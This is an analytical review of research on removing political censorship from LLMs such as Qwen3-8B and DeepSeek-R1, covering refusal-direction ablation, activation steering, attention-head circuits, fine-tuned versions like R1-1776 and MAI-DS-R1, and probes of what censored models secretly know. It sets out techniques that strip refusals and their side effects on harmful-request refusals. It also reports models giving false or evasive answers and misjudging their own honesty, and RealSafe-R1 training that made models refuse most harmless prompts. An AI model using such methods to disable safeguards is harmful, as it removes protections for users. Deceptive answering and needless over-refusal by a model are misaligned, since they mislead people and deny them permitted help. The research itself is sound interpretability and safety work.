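The other three models were GLM-4-9B, Phi-4-mini and a model that Frank calls DeepSeek-R1, which is the distilled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, not the full R1. According to the paper, removing the political direction from these models removes the censorship, and "the model simply answers the question". The paper's hand-labeled results, which are pooled across the models, give this claim much weaker support. Each column in the table covers 32 answers.

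| Answer | No edit | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive in the government's favor | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Made-up content | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Accurate answers rose from 46.9% to 53.1%, a gain of two answers. If the columns are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 18 percentage points to a rise of about 31. The experiment is too small to show whether the edit made the models more accurate.

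Removing the safety direction worked about as well as removing the political one. The unedited models gave 20 answers that were at least partly factual, compared with 24 after the political direction was removed and 25 after the safety direction was removed. If the political direction controlled censorship in these models, removing it should have helped noticeably more than removing a direction built from other material.

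There was also little open censorship to remove. At most one of the 32 unedited answers was a refusal, since the other 31 were labelled accurate, partly factual, evasive or made-up. Evasive answers fell only from six to four after the edit.

The edit caused less damage in these three models than in Qwen3-8B. None of the edited models substituted a wrong event, and made-up content did not increase. But this may be because the edit had little effect on them. The pooled counts also can't show that any one of the three models began to answer accurately, because each column has only about ten answers per model.

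### Too few refusals to test

Frank tested the unrelated control directions, such as sentiment, at six layers in each of five models. The table gives the results as numbers of prompts, converted from percentages.

| Model | Prompts | Refused without an edit | Largest change from a control direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 17 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 6 | 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 48 | 5 | 2 |
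| Phi-4-mini | 48 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48 | 2 | 2 |

The paper states that removing the political direction ended all refusals in every model. The distilled R1 had two refusals to begin with, a baseline rate of 4.2%. A control edit changed the same number of its answers, so this test is not evidence that the political direction had any special effect on that model. The test also misses most of the distilled R1's censorship, because the model usually gives the government's account instead of refusing.

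In Phi-4-mini, one control edit more than doubled the number of refused prompts, from three to seven. The paper describes this difference of four prompts as a single prompt flip.

Qwen3-8B provides the best test because it refused 17 prompts and the controls changed that count by at most two. But the result depends on which political direction Frank removed. Removing the direction computed from Tiananmen prompts cut refusals from about 100% to zero. Removing one computed from eight political topics cut them only from 23.6% to about 18.4%, a drop of roughly four prompts out of 72. Frank suggests that averaging over many topics diluted the effect on each one.

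Removing a broad political direction from Qwen3-8B left most refusals in place, which could also mean that the model has no general mechanism for political refusals. Its activations do contain a general political signal, since a probe can identify political prompts on unfamiliar topics. But refusals may depend on more specific information, such as whether the prompt is about Tiananmen.

In the Qwen3-8B experiment, half of the eight Tiananmen prompts used to measure the effect had also helped to choose the strength of the edit. To fix this, Frank repeated the experiment with separate prompts and reports that the edit eliminated refusals at every layer. But the unedited model already answered both new Tiananmen prompts and all eight additional political ones, so the edit had no refusals to remove and the rerun can't confirm the original effect. After the edit, the model refused one of the eight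 political prompts at two of the six layers.

### Are political censorship and safety refusals separate?

If a model used the same mechanism to refuse political questions and harmful requests, removing the censorship would also make it less safe. To check for overlap, Frank compared the political direction with the safety direction computed from 120 prompt pairs. These are the angles between them at the earliest and latest layers reported for each model.

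| Model | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89° | 87° |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 92° | 87° |
| Phi-4-mini | 89° | 89° |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 98° | 91° |
| GLM-4-9B | 22° | 93° |

The two directions are nearly perpendicular at every layer in four of the models. They overlap in GLM's early layers, but most of that overlap disappears with a broader set of political prompts.

The angle determines how much removing one direction directly changes the other. If p is the political direction and s the safety direction, both of length 1, then removing p from an activation h gives

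new component along s = h·s − (h·p)(p·s)

where p·s is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose h has a political component of 10. At 87° the cosine is about 0.05, so the safety component changes by 0.5. At 22° the cosine is 0.93, and it changes by 9.3. In the distilled R1, then, an edit to the political direction should leave the safety direction almost untouched at that layer.

Frank computed one direction by comparing political prompts with neutral ones and the other by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, so the angle between them measures how differently the model represents the two subjects. Both subjects could still lead to the same refusal mechanism later in the model's computation. Joad and colleagues built their directions from different kinds of refusal and found much more overlap.

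Two directions chosen at random would also usually be nearly perpendicular. The cosine between them in a space of d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.017 for the 3,584 dimensions of the distilled R1. Almost any two unrelated subjects would therefore look separate by this measure.

Frank proposes that the two behaviors may interact in Qwen3-8B despite the angle between their directions, because removing the safety direction reportedly ends the model's political censorship. The answers discussed above don't support this. With the safety direction removed, 35% of them were still refusals, another 23% were evasive, and none were fully accurate.

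### A DeepSeek model with an Alibaba base

Frank attributes many of the differences between models to the companies that trained them. The distilled R1 is a poor representative of DeepSeek in a comparison of companies, because its internal features could come from the Alibaba model it was built on.

Qwen3-8B substituted wrong events and the distilled R1 did not. Both descend from Alibaba models, so Alibaba's role alone can't explain the wrong events. The difference could come from a change between Qwen generations, DeepSeek's training, or the edit affecting the two models differently.

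The evidence that political directions don't transfer between different companies' models comes from a single pair of models. Frank applied Qwen3-8B's direction to GLM-4-9B, where it had a cosine of 0.004 with GLM's own direction and reduced refusals only from five of 48 prompts to four. But because the two models were trained separately, the 500th number in one model's activations has no particular relationship to the 500th number in the other's. The cosine would therefore be close to zero even if both models worked in exactly the same way.

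A fairer test would use Qwen2.5-7B and the distilled R1, which have activations of the same size and a common ancestor. If Qwen2.5-7B's political direction worked in the distilled model, DeepSeek's fine-tuning probably left an inherited mechanism in place.

### Steering an 80-billion-parameter reasoning model

*Refusal Steering*, from the company Multiverse Computing, provides stronger evidence that political refusals can be reduced separately from safety refusals. Its main test model was Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, an Alibaba reasoning model that refused most of the political test questions, so there was much more refusal to remove than in Frank's experiments.

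The researchers first scored how strongly each prompt leads to a refusal. The model wrote five answers, and a judge, GPT-OSS-20B, gave each one a label z of 1 for a refusal or −1 for an answer. The score is a weighted average,

c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅z₅

in which the weights add up to 1 and answers that the model finds more probable count for more. With equal weights, four refusals and one answer give a score of 0.6. The judge saw only the final answers, not the chains of thought.

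According to the paper, the model produced its five answers by always choosing the most probable next token. If so, the answers should be almost identical, and differences between their labels would mostly come from the judge, which did sample at random. The score would then measure how consistently the judge labels one answer more than how often the model refuses.

The judge also counted state propaganda, changes of subject and omissions as refusals. This is sensible for models that seldom refuse openly, but it means the paper's refusal rates aren't comparable with those from studies that count only open refusals.

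To compute the steering direction, the researchers started with the difference between average activations for refused and answered prompts. They then reduced the parts of it along which ordinary prompts vary a lot anyway:

v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ is the difference between the averages, Σ describes how activations vary among answered prompts, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If Δ is (3, 4) and the two coordinates vary independently with variances of 1 and 9, the result is close to (3/1, 4/9) = (3, 0.44). The second coordinate has the larger difference, but it is a less reliable sign of refusal because it varies more. The most successful version also gave more weight to prompts with clearer scores and measured activations from a neutral point, as Cyberey and Evans had done.

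While the model wrote, the researchers added a small multiple of this direction at several layers to steer it away from refusal. They tested the effect on 340 sensitive questions about China and the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench.

| Model | Political refusals, before and after | Harmful requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | 92.4% → 23.8% | 99% → 99% |
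| Qwen3-Next-4B-Thinking | 81.5% → 34.7% | 98% → 78% |
| Qwen3-Next-4B-Instruct | 89.1% → 32.7% | 99% → 55% |

The largest model refused 81 political questions, down from about 314, while its refusal rate for harmful requests stayed the same. This result is better evidence that the two kinds of refusal are controlled separately than the angle between two directions, because it measures what the model does. However, a low political refusal rate is not entirely a success, because some of the political prompts ask for help with incitement or other activities with serious legal consequences. For this reason, the researchers had considered 30% to 40% a reasonable target.

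The result for the 80-billion-parameter model is the best of eight versions, which combined four ways of computing the direction with two sets of training prompts. The other seven lowered refusals of harmful requests to between 81% and 92%. The simplest method, a difference between averages, reduced political refusals to 33.2% with the smaller training set, but it also lowered refusals of harmful requests to 81%. The refinements therefore mattered most for keeping the model safe. Because the researchers compared the eight versions on the same tests they report, the result might be somewhat worse on new prompts.

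They suggest that the small models represent all refusals similarly, while the large one represents them separately. The automatic search also chose a different strength and number of layers for each model, which could account for part of the difference. JailbreakBench's requests are direct, so they can't show whether the steered models became easier to jailbreak.

The steering had little effect on most of the large model's other abilities. Its score on grade-school mathematics fell by half a point, and its score for following instructions didn't change. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, its health score was unaffected and its philosophy score fell from 73.0% to 69.5%, but its engineering score fell substantially, from 76.9% to 67.7%.

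*Refusal Steering* didn't check whether the new answers were true. That matters because a judge looking only for refusals would also have counted the answers about Pearl Harbor in Frank's Qwen3-8B results as successes.

Applying the same direction in reverse raised the large model's refusal rate on questions about politics around the world from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on ordinary prompts. The questions covered subjects such as Britain's health service and the European Union, so a direction learned mainly from Chinese topics affected politics in general. Pushing political refusals toward 100% made the model refuse most ordinary prompts too.

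### Gate and amplifier heads

Steering changes a signal without showing which parts of the model use it. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank searched for attention heads that turn a detected topic into a refusal. Frank analyzed Qwen3-8B in the most detail, using 120 pairs of political and neutral questions, then applied the same methods to Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B and ran a shorter set of tests on nine other models, none of them DeepSeek models.

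Frank began the search by estimating how much each of Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads directly raises the score of refusal words relative to the first word of an ordinary answer. Frank then weakened the political signal in individual heads and measured how much more likely an ordinary answer became. The layer 17 head that Frank eventually identified as the most important trigger ranked below 150th on the first measure but sixth on the second.

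The decisive test swapped a head's activations between the two prompts of a pair. For each pair, the model wrote the beginning of an answer to the neutral question. Frank then measured the loss L, the average negative log probability per token of that text, after each of the two prompts. The gap between them is

G = L(political) − L(neutral)

A head is necessary if giving it the activations from the neutral prompt makes the neutral answer more likely after the political prompt. It is sufficient if the opposite swap makes that answer less likely after the neutral prompt:

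necessity = [L(political) − L(political, head swapped)] / G

sufficiency = [L(neutral, head swapped) − L(neutral)] / G

For the head in layer 17, necessity was 1.1% and sufficiency was 0.3%. If the loss were 5 after the political prompt and 1 after the neutral one, replacing the head's activations would lower the 5 to about 4.96, and the opposite swap would raise the 1 to about 1.01. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, because none of 10,000 random reshuffles of the signs of the effects produced a result as strong. But it is tiny, and Frank tested only the ten most promising heads this way, so a better candidate could exist elsewhere.

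The test also doesn't separate censorship from ordinary differences in subject. Even an uncensored model would assign a lower probability to the start of an answer about the Berlin Wall after a question about Tiananmen than after one about the Berlin Wall. A head that only identifies which event the question is about could therefore score as both necessary and sufficient. Using an accurate answer to the political question as the target would avoid this problem.

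Frank calls the head in layer 17 a gate because it attends to the politically sensitive word in the prompt and seems to trigger later heads. The later heads, which Frank calls amplifiers, are in layers 22 and 23 and attend mainly to formatting and position. All these heads are in the middle of the network, where removing the political direction had also worked best.

To check whether the amplifiers depend on the gate, Frank switched the gate off and measured how strongly six later heads pushed toward refusal. Five weakened, by 5% to 26%, and the sixth grew 10% stronger. For two of the five, the confidence interval barely excludes zero. In a smaller check with 20 pairs of questions, switching off the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths and 7.7% for the most disruptive random head.

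The later heads therefore depend partly on the gate but keep most of their strength without it, so the name "gate" is misleading if it suggests that nothing gets through once the head is off. MLP layers also contribute. On another internal measure, swapping the activations of the most influential ones had an effect of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for the gate.

Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B showed a similar pattern in different layers. Switching off the main head weakened three of five later heads in Phi-4-mini and two of three in Gemma-2-2B.

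Frank also found that Qwen3-8B's push toward refusal was almost the same at the last token of the prompt as at the first token of the answer, which suggests that the response is largely determined before the model writes anything. But at least part of the censorship sometimes comes later, since Qiu and colleagues found topics that the full R1 discussed in its chain of thought and then left out of its answer.

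### What the heads do to actual answers

An attention head can change internal measurements without changing what a model says. Frank's most careful test of this was in Phi-4-mini and used harmful requests instead of political questions. People labeled 33 answers per condition without knowing which edit had produced each one.

| Heads edited in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
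| The gate head | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An older selection of 26 heads | 14 |

Editing the gate alone had almost no effect, but editing ten of Phi-4-mini's 768 heads, in different layers, ended three quarters of the refusals. The choice of heads mattered more than their number, since the larger selection ended fewer refusals. After the experiment, Frank chose 198 answers to have labeled without looking at their content, and the labelers agreed on 194 of them.

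In Gemma-2-2B, editing all the selected groups of heads together reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29, even though the gate had a stronger measured effect there than in any of the other 11 models. Internal measurements also predicted individual answers poorly in Phi-4-mini. Across all the edits, a larger drop in the internal political or safety signal correlated with fewer refusals (0.43). Within each edit there was almost no correlation (−0.09), although most edits left too little variation in refusals to measure it well.

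The human-labeled test did not include the Qwen3-8B gate, so the gate's effect on political answers is still unknown. Testing it would require many more questions that the model normally refuses, because the set of 120 has only nine refusals and eight of them concern the same event.

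## Removing censorship by further training, and what the models still know

Removing a direction or switching off a head works only if researchers have found the right part of the model to edit. Further training doesn't require them to find it, because a company supplies the answers it wants and training adjusts the parameters that produce them. Several companies have altered R1 or similar models this way, and in published tests the retrained models answer almost every political question. Those tests are weaker evidence of what the original models knew, because a retrained model may be repeating facts from its new training data.

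### How Perplexity made R1-1776

The AI search company Perplexity announced R1-1776 on February 18, 2025, according to TestingCatalog. The model is the full 671-billion-parameter R1, trained further to remove political censorship, and its weights are public.

The best-known figures about R1 1776's training come from Perplexity's own list of steps, quoted in Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship*. Human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity used these topics to develop a multilingual classifier, then collected user prompts that the classifier flagged with high confidence. It kept only prompts that users had agreed to let it use for training and removed those containing personal information, which left 40,000 prompts.

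The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes these as prompts that had triggered censored responses. Perplexity lists them only as prompts that triggered the classifier, so R1 may have answered some of them normally.

According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Perplexity produced a factual answer and a chain of thought in R1's usual style for each prompt, then fine-tuned R1 on them. Perplexity reported that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the biggest challenges, but The Decoder points out that it did not disclose their source. If R1 generated the answers under some other prompt, the facts must already have been stored in it, but if people or another company's model wrote them, R1-1776 could have learned the facts during retraining.

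eWeek gives an example of the change. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 made no forecast and repeated China's claim to Taiwan. R1-1776 gave a financial analysis that covered possible Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

### What Perplexity tested

Perplexity's Hugging Face page *R1 1776* describes a test on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how often each model evaded a question or gave an overly sanitized answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports the results.

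| Model | Responses rated as censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 5% |
| o3-mini | about 1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| R1-1776 | 0% |

None of the 1,000 responses were censored, so the true rate on similar questions is probably below 0.4%. DeepSeek-V3's result is surprising, because Naseh and colleagues found that V3 censored only 13.4% of the prompts that R1 censored. Perplexity's judges also counted sanitized answers as censored, which may explain much of the difference. If so, V3 is less open about Chinese politics than the 13.4% figure suggests, and R1 may have inherited more of its censorship from V3.

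Perplexity's test measured evasion, so a confident answer with the wrong date could still have passed. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the test covered topics outside the training data. If it didn't, the results can't show whether R1-1776 learned to answer political questions in general or only questions about the 300 topics in that data. The test also did not cover harmful requests.

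Perplexity compared the two models' reasoning on the public benchmarks MMLU, DROP, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The scores differed by a few tenths of a point on the first three. On AIME 2024, R1-1776 scored 79.8% and R1 scored 80.96%, a gap of about a third of one problem.

All four benchmarks are in English. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the model card for another retrained version of R1, reports a "significant regression" for R1-1776 on a Chinese-language test of school mathematics. Perplexity's training may therefore have damaged the model's Chinese reasoning, which the English benchmarks could not detect.

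### The 8-bit version that refused again

Perplexity also released a 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776, based on the R1 distillation of Llama. Rager and colleagues searched it for refused topics with the method they had used on the original distilled model. The full-precision and quantized versions gave very different results.

Quantization stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. At 16 bits per weight, the full precision here, 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes. At 8 bits they take up about 70. A simple 8-bit scheme rounds every weight to a multiple of some step size:

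stored weight = step × round(weight / step)

With a step of 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.12. Companies quantize models to make them cheaper to run and expect the answers to stay nearly the same.

The 8-bit version refused ten groups of topics that are sensitive in China, while the full-precision version refused none of them. The original distilled model also refused most of these, including Taiwan and human rights. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit version left its chain of thought empty and gave a stock refusal. The full-precision version reasoned about the question and described the protests.

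Rager and colleagues saw similar censorship in Perplexity's live API. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the API was running the quantized version, although the company had evaluated the full-precision version during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

### Was the censorship just under the surface?

The 8-bit result suggests that Perplexity's training suppressed the old refusals without erasing them. Rounding errors could make a model incoherent, but they would be very unlikely to produce the same stock refusal on the same topics. The refusal must still have been in the weights, and the small changes from rounding were enough to bring it back.

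Rounding can erase a small change to a single weight, since 0.121 and 0.122 both round to 0.12. But if training raised many weights by 0.001, about one in ten would cross a rounding boundary and jump by 0.01, so the average change would survive. Quantization therefore adds random errors to the retrained model rather than restoring the original.

The fault may be narrower than that. The distilled R1 models begin a reply either by reasoning or by closing the chain of thought immediately. Perplexity trained its model on answers that followed a written chain of thought, so the training may never have changed what the model says after an empty one. If rounding errors from quantization made the model skip its reasoning, the old refusal would return. The empty chain in the Tiananmen example fits this explanation, and researchers could test it by forcing an empty chain on the full-precision model.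 If that model also refuses, Perplexity's training had left those refusals in place, and quantization only made them appear.

The 8-bit version also did not regain all of the censorship. It answered requests about protests and subversive content, which the distilled model had refused before Perplexity retrained it.

A difference in software could have caused the refusals, since the way a program starts each reply affects whether these models reason. That is less likely because the same problem appeared in Perplexity's own service. But the audit covers only one model family, and it tested only one level of quantization, so it doesn't show how much rounding it takes to restore the refusals.

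The 70-billion-parameter model is also a poor guide to the full R1-1776, because it probably had less censorship to remove. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* excluded the R1 distillation of Llama because, in early experiments, it produced falsehoods about sensitive topics much less often than the full R1.

### Microsoft's version

Microsoft retrained the full R1 on far more data to produce MAI-DS-R1. The announcement by Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues describes about 350,000 examples on topics that R1 blocked. The team collected keywords, turned them into questions and translated the questions into various languages. R1 and Microsoft's internal models then wrote the answers and chains of thought. R1 could evidently produce some of the missing answers itself, although the announcement doesn't give its share. Microsoft also added 110,000 examples that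 teach a model when not to comply, taken from the publicly available safety data for the Tulu 3 models.

The researchers tested the models on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages. MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3% and R1-1776 99.1%, a difference of about seven prompts that could easily be chance. The R1-1776 result is useful because it comes from a company other than Perplexity and is close to Perplexity's own figure of 100%. MAI-DS-R1's answer rate was 2.2 times R1's, which puts R1 at about 45%. R1 did much worse in Perplexity's test, so the two companies probably used different questions, different standards or both.

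An internal language model at Microsoft also scored the answers from 0 to 4 for how well they addressed the question. MAI-DS-R1 scored 1.3 times as high as R1-1776. Hassan and colleagues describe R1-1776's answers as factual but templated and sometimes less relevant. The score measures relevance, so neither company's published test shows how many of the new answers were true.

Microsoft used almost nine times as many political examples as Perplexity and got nearly the same answer rate. Perplexity's 40,000 examples were therefore enough to stop almost all refusals. A much smaller number might also have worked, but neither company reports trying one.

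### Removing censorship by removing weights

In November 2025, Multiverse Computing, the company behind *Refusal Steering*, announced a compressed version of R1 with more than 300 billion fewer parameters. According to the company's *DeepSeek R1 Uncensored* (2025), its software can find and remove the weights that store political restrictions. The company then put the model through what it calls a healing process to restore its accuracy.

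The announcement doesn't establish that political censorship has its own set of weights, which would be strong evidence that it is separate from the rest of the model. Multiverse removed close to half of the model's parameters and then repaired it, so either step could have ended the censorship. Showing that particular weights cause the censorship would require removing only those weights from the full model and comparing the result with removing an equal number at random.

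The company has since released altered versions of other models. Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) describes a model that was made without new training data and behaves identically to the original on uncensored prompts. If the release relies on the method in the company's *Refusal Steering*, the claim of identical behavior is stronger than the company's research supports, because *Refusal Steering* reports a nine-point drop on engineering questions for the same Qwen model.

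Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) gives more detail on lost abilities. The altered GLM 5.1 scored within one to three points of the original on most benchmarks, but its score fell from 42 to 38 on TerminalBench and rose from 25.6 to 30.2 on LiveCodeBench. The altered Qwen model lost about 3.5 points on an instruction-following test.

### Did the altered models become less safe?

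Removing political refusals could also weaken refusals of harmful requests. Hassan and colleagues tested for this with 320 HarmBench requests, judging the chains of thought and the final answers separately. MAI-DS-R1's attack success rate was less than half that of either R1 or R1-1776.

This result shows that a developer can train a model to refuse less on one subject and more on another. It doesn't show that removing censorship is harmless, because Microsoft added safety examples at the same time. Part of the gain may come from the copyright category, since MAI-DS-R1 declines to write out song lyrics and R1 does not. But MAI-DS-R1 also did better in nearly all the other categories.

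Perplexity's R1-1776 is a better test of removing censorship alone, because the published accounts of its training don't mention any safety examples. Microsoft's announcement includes three sample requests, for song lyrics, car theft methods and a romance scam script. R1 and R1-1776 complied with all three, while MAI-DS-R1 declined all three. Three requests are too few to show whether Perplexity made R1 less safe. R1 already complied with many harmful requests, so it had fewer refusals to lose than a better protected model would.

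Rager and colleagues provide some evidence about the smaller version. The 8-bit R1-1776-70B still refused requests about weapons, self-harm, fraud and most other common harms. It answered requests about drugs and academic dishonesty, which the distilled model had refused. Llama-3.3-70B, the model DeepSeek had started from, also answered these, so the retrained model was no more permissive than Llama on those two topics.

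Multiverse says that all of its altered models keep their safety protections. *Refusal Steering* provides the most detailed support, but its results are mixed. The 80-billion-parameter model still refused harmful requests, while two smaller models lost many of their refusals. A result for one model therefore may not hold for another, even with the same method.

### Adding refusals with small datasets

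Fine-tuning can also add refusals. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) taught five distilled R1 models to refuse harmful requests, using 15,000 examples that R1 itself generated.

The researchers had noticed that R1 often mentions the risks of a request in its reasoning and then complies anyway. So they gave R1 clearly harmful prompts, two thirds of them direct requests and one third jailbreaks, with an instruction to refuse if it found an obvious risk. They kept only responses that contained an explicit refusal. They had also tried giving R1 detailed safety policies, but it sometimes avoided them by placing a request in a less restricted category.

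The models trained on the data once, in batches of 128, for about 117 steps. Afterwards, all five scored 0.00 for harmful compliance on direct StrongReject requests, where 1 is the worst score. The 32-billion-parameter model had previously scored 0.25. Under one automated jailbreak method, its score fell from 0.73 to 0.27, so its new refusals were less reliable against that attack than against direct requests.

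The training also made the models refuse harmless requests. XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. The last column is the refusal rate for unsafe prompts minus the rate for safe ones, which measures how well each model tells them apart.

| Distilled model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 35.5% → 85.5% | 18.0% → 72.0% | 17.5 → 13.5 |
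| Qwen-7B | 35.5% → 98.0% | 8.4% → 88.8% | 27.1 → 9.2 |
| Llama-8B | 24.5% → 87.0% | 6.8% → 35.6% | 17.7 → 51.4 |
| Qwen-14B | 24.5% → 87.0% | 4.8% → 23.6% | 19.7 → 63.4 |
| Qwen-32B | 26.5% → 81.0% | 4.8% → 18.8% | 21.7 → 62.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model refused almost nine out of ten safe prompts and became worse at telling them from unsafe ones. These results are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' description of the increase in refusals of safe prompts as slight. The training data probably contributed to the increase, since it contained only refusals and no answers to harmless questions.

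Size doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the 7-billion and 8-billion-parameter models gave very different results. The two models that did worst are the ones DeepSeek built from Alibaba's mathematics models. They may have had less general training to help them tell a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous.

The paper also reports that reasoning ability was unaffected, based on an average over five benchmarks. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 69.65 to 70.32. But one of the five, TruthfulQA, measures truthfulness, and the model's score on it rose by 7.6 points. On the other four, which cover mathematics, science and coding, the average fell from 71.0 to 69.9, a small loss for such a large change in refusals.

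Researchers have added refusals with even less data. *STAR-1* (2025) used about 1,000 examples, Yin and colleagues repaired two distilled models with 700 selected examples, and Yong and Bach needed as few as 50 for another reasoning model.

These totals can't be compared directly with the 40,000 prompts behind R1-1776, because Perplexity did not look for the smallest set that would work. Qi and colleagues undid Llama 2's refusals with just 100 examples, and Naseh and colleagues used just 10 to teach a Qwen model to censor most questions about Taiwan. The number of examples is therefore weak evidence of how deep a behavior goes, unless researchers both add and remove the behavior in the same model with similar data.

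### How much do censored models know?

Measuring what a censored model knows requires a method that does not teach it the answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* does this for two Alibaba models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and the Great Leap Forward. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and the researchers kept the 100 with the least accurate answers. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and 90 for the test. Refusals received a middling accuracy score, so the selection favored questions that drew false answers over those the model always refused.

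To build a list of correct facts, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini answer every question 20 times. They kept facts that appeared in at least three answers and passed a check by a Google model. This produced more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about symbols of the Tiananmen protests, for example, the list includes candles and the Goddess of Democracy statue.

Each Qwen model then answered every question ten times. A fact counted as recovered if the ten answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. The researchers compared the ordinary models with several methods of drawing out more facts:

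- Honesty fine-tuning used examples on unrelated subjects in which a model answers honestly despite instructions to deceive, or admits to an earlier deception.
- Example answers placed truthful replies to unrelated questions before the test question.
- Plain-text continuation had the model continue a document outside the usual chat format.
- Refusal removal used existing versions of the models without their refusal direction, which had also received light repair training.
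- Honesty steering added a direction computed by comparing activations on identical statements, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate.

| Method | Facts recovered, Qwen3-32B | Facts recovered, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Example answers | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| Plain-text continuation | 85.1% | 60.9% |
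| Refusal removal | 85.7% | 42.5% |
| Honesty steering | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8% | 97.8% |

Honesty fine-tuning nearly tripled the facts recovered from the smaller model. It also cut the share of facts that the model mostly contradicted from 43.8% to 20.2%, so the model was not just producing more claims and getting some right by luck. The larger model gained only 8.5 points, and this gain is much less certain because each figure has a standard error of more than three points.

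The fine-tuning data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so it could not have taught the models these facts. A Western model wrote some of the data, and the researchers considered whether facts could have leaked in from it. Training generally worked better when the censored models wrote the examples themselves, which rules out the Western model as the main source.

The focus on honesty may not be the only reason the training worked. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, while training on the same questions with answers from a DeepSeek model made them less so. Almost any further training might weaken censorship somewhat, unless the new answers come from another censored model.

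Letting the Qwen models reason did not help them recover more facts. The smaller model recovered 22.3% of the facts with reasoning, slightly less than without it. The full R1, by contrast, gave uncensored answers to nearly all of Naseh and colleagues' prompts once the researchers made it start a chain of thought. Skipping reasoning therefore can't be what causes the censorship in these Qwen models.

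The two prompting-only methods also worked on larger models. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the updated version of the full R1, produced 26.1% of the facts normally, 86.7% with plain-text continuation and 92.0% with example answers. MiniMax-M2.5 reached 91.7% at best, and Qwen3.5-397B reached 80.5%. Since R1-0528 produced so many of these facts without retraining, Perplexity probably did not have to teach R1 most of the well-known ones.

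### Can a model recognize its own false answers?

A model might also reveal knowledge by judging an answer that it would not give. The researchers showed the Qwen models their own earlier answers and measured how well they could tell false ones from truthful ones. The score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of false answers flagged + share of truthful answers accepted)

Guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of the false answers and accepted 91.7% of the truthful ones, for a score of 86.3%.

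| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the answer | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The model judges it as another model's answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The model says whether its own last answer was false | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| A probe reads the model's activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Both models were good at judging whether an answer was truthful when it appeared to come from another model. When asked about its own last answer, the smaller model did worse than guessing, because it was more likely to say it had been untruthful after a truthful answer than after a false one. The censorship therefore seems to affect what the model says about itself more than its ability to judge the same text.

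The probes were trained on unrelated statements paired with instructions to be accurate or inaccurate. They also worked on political answers, which suggests that the models' activations carry some information about whether a censored statement is true.

These scores are probably higher than they would be in practice. The researchers left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, and those are likely to be the hardest to judge. The smaller model's percentages also suggest that it was tested on only about 31 truthful answers. It wrongly flagged 29% of them as another model's falsehoods, but with so few answers the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 48%. A model could also sometimes spot a false answer by its propaganda style without knowing the facts.

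### Withheld facts and missing facts

A fact counts as withheld if the model can state it after a change that gave it no information about the subject. By that standard, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking withheld close to half of the facts on the list, the difference between 26.5% and 73.2%. Qwen3-32B withheld a smaller share, because it already stated more than two thirds of the facts at least some of the time.

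The standard is not perfect, since a model can guess some facts, for example, that people use candles to remember the dead. Running the same test on a model that had never seen text about these subjects would show how many facts a model can guess.

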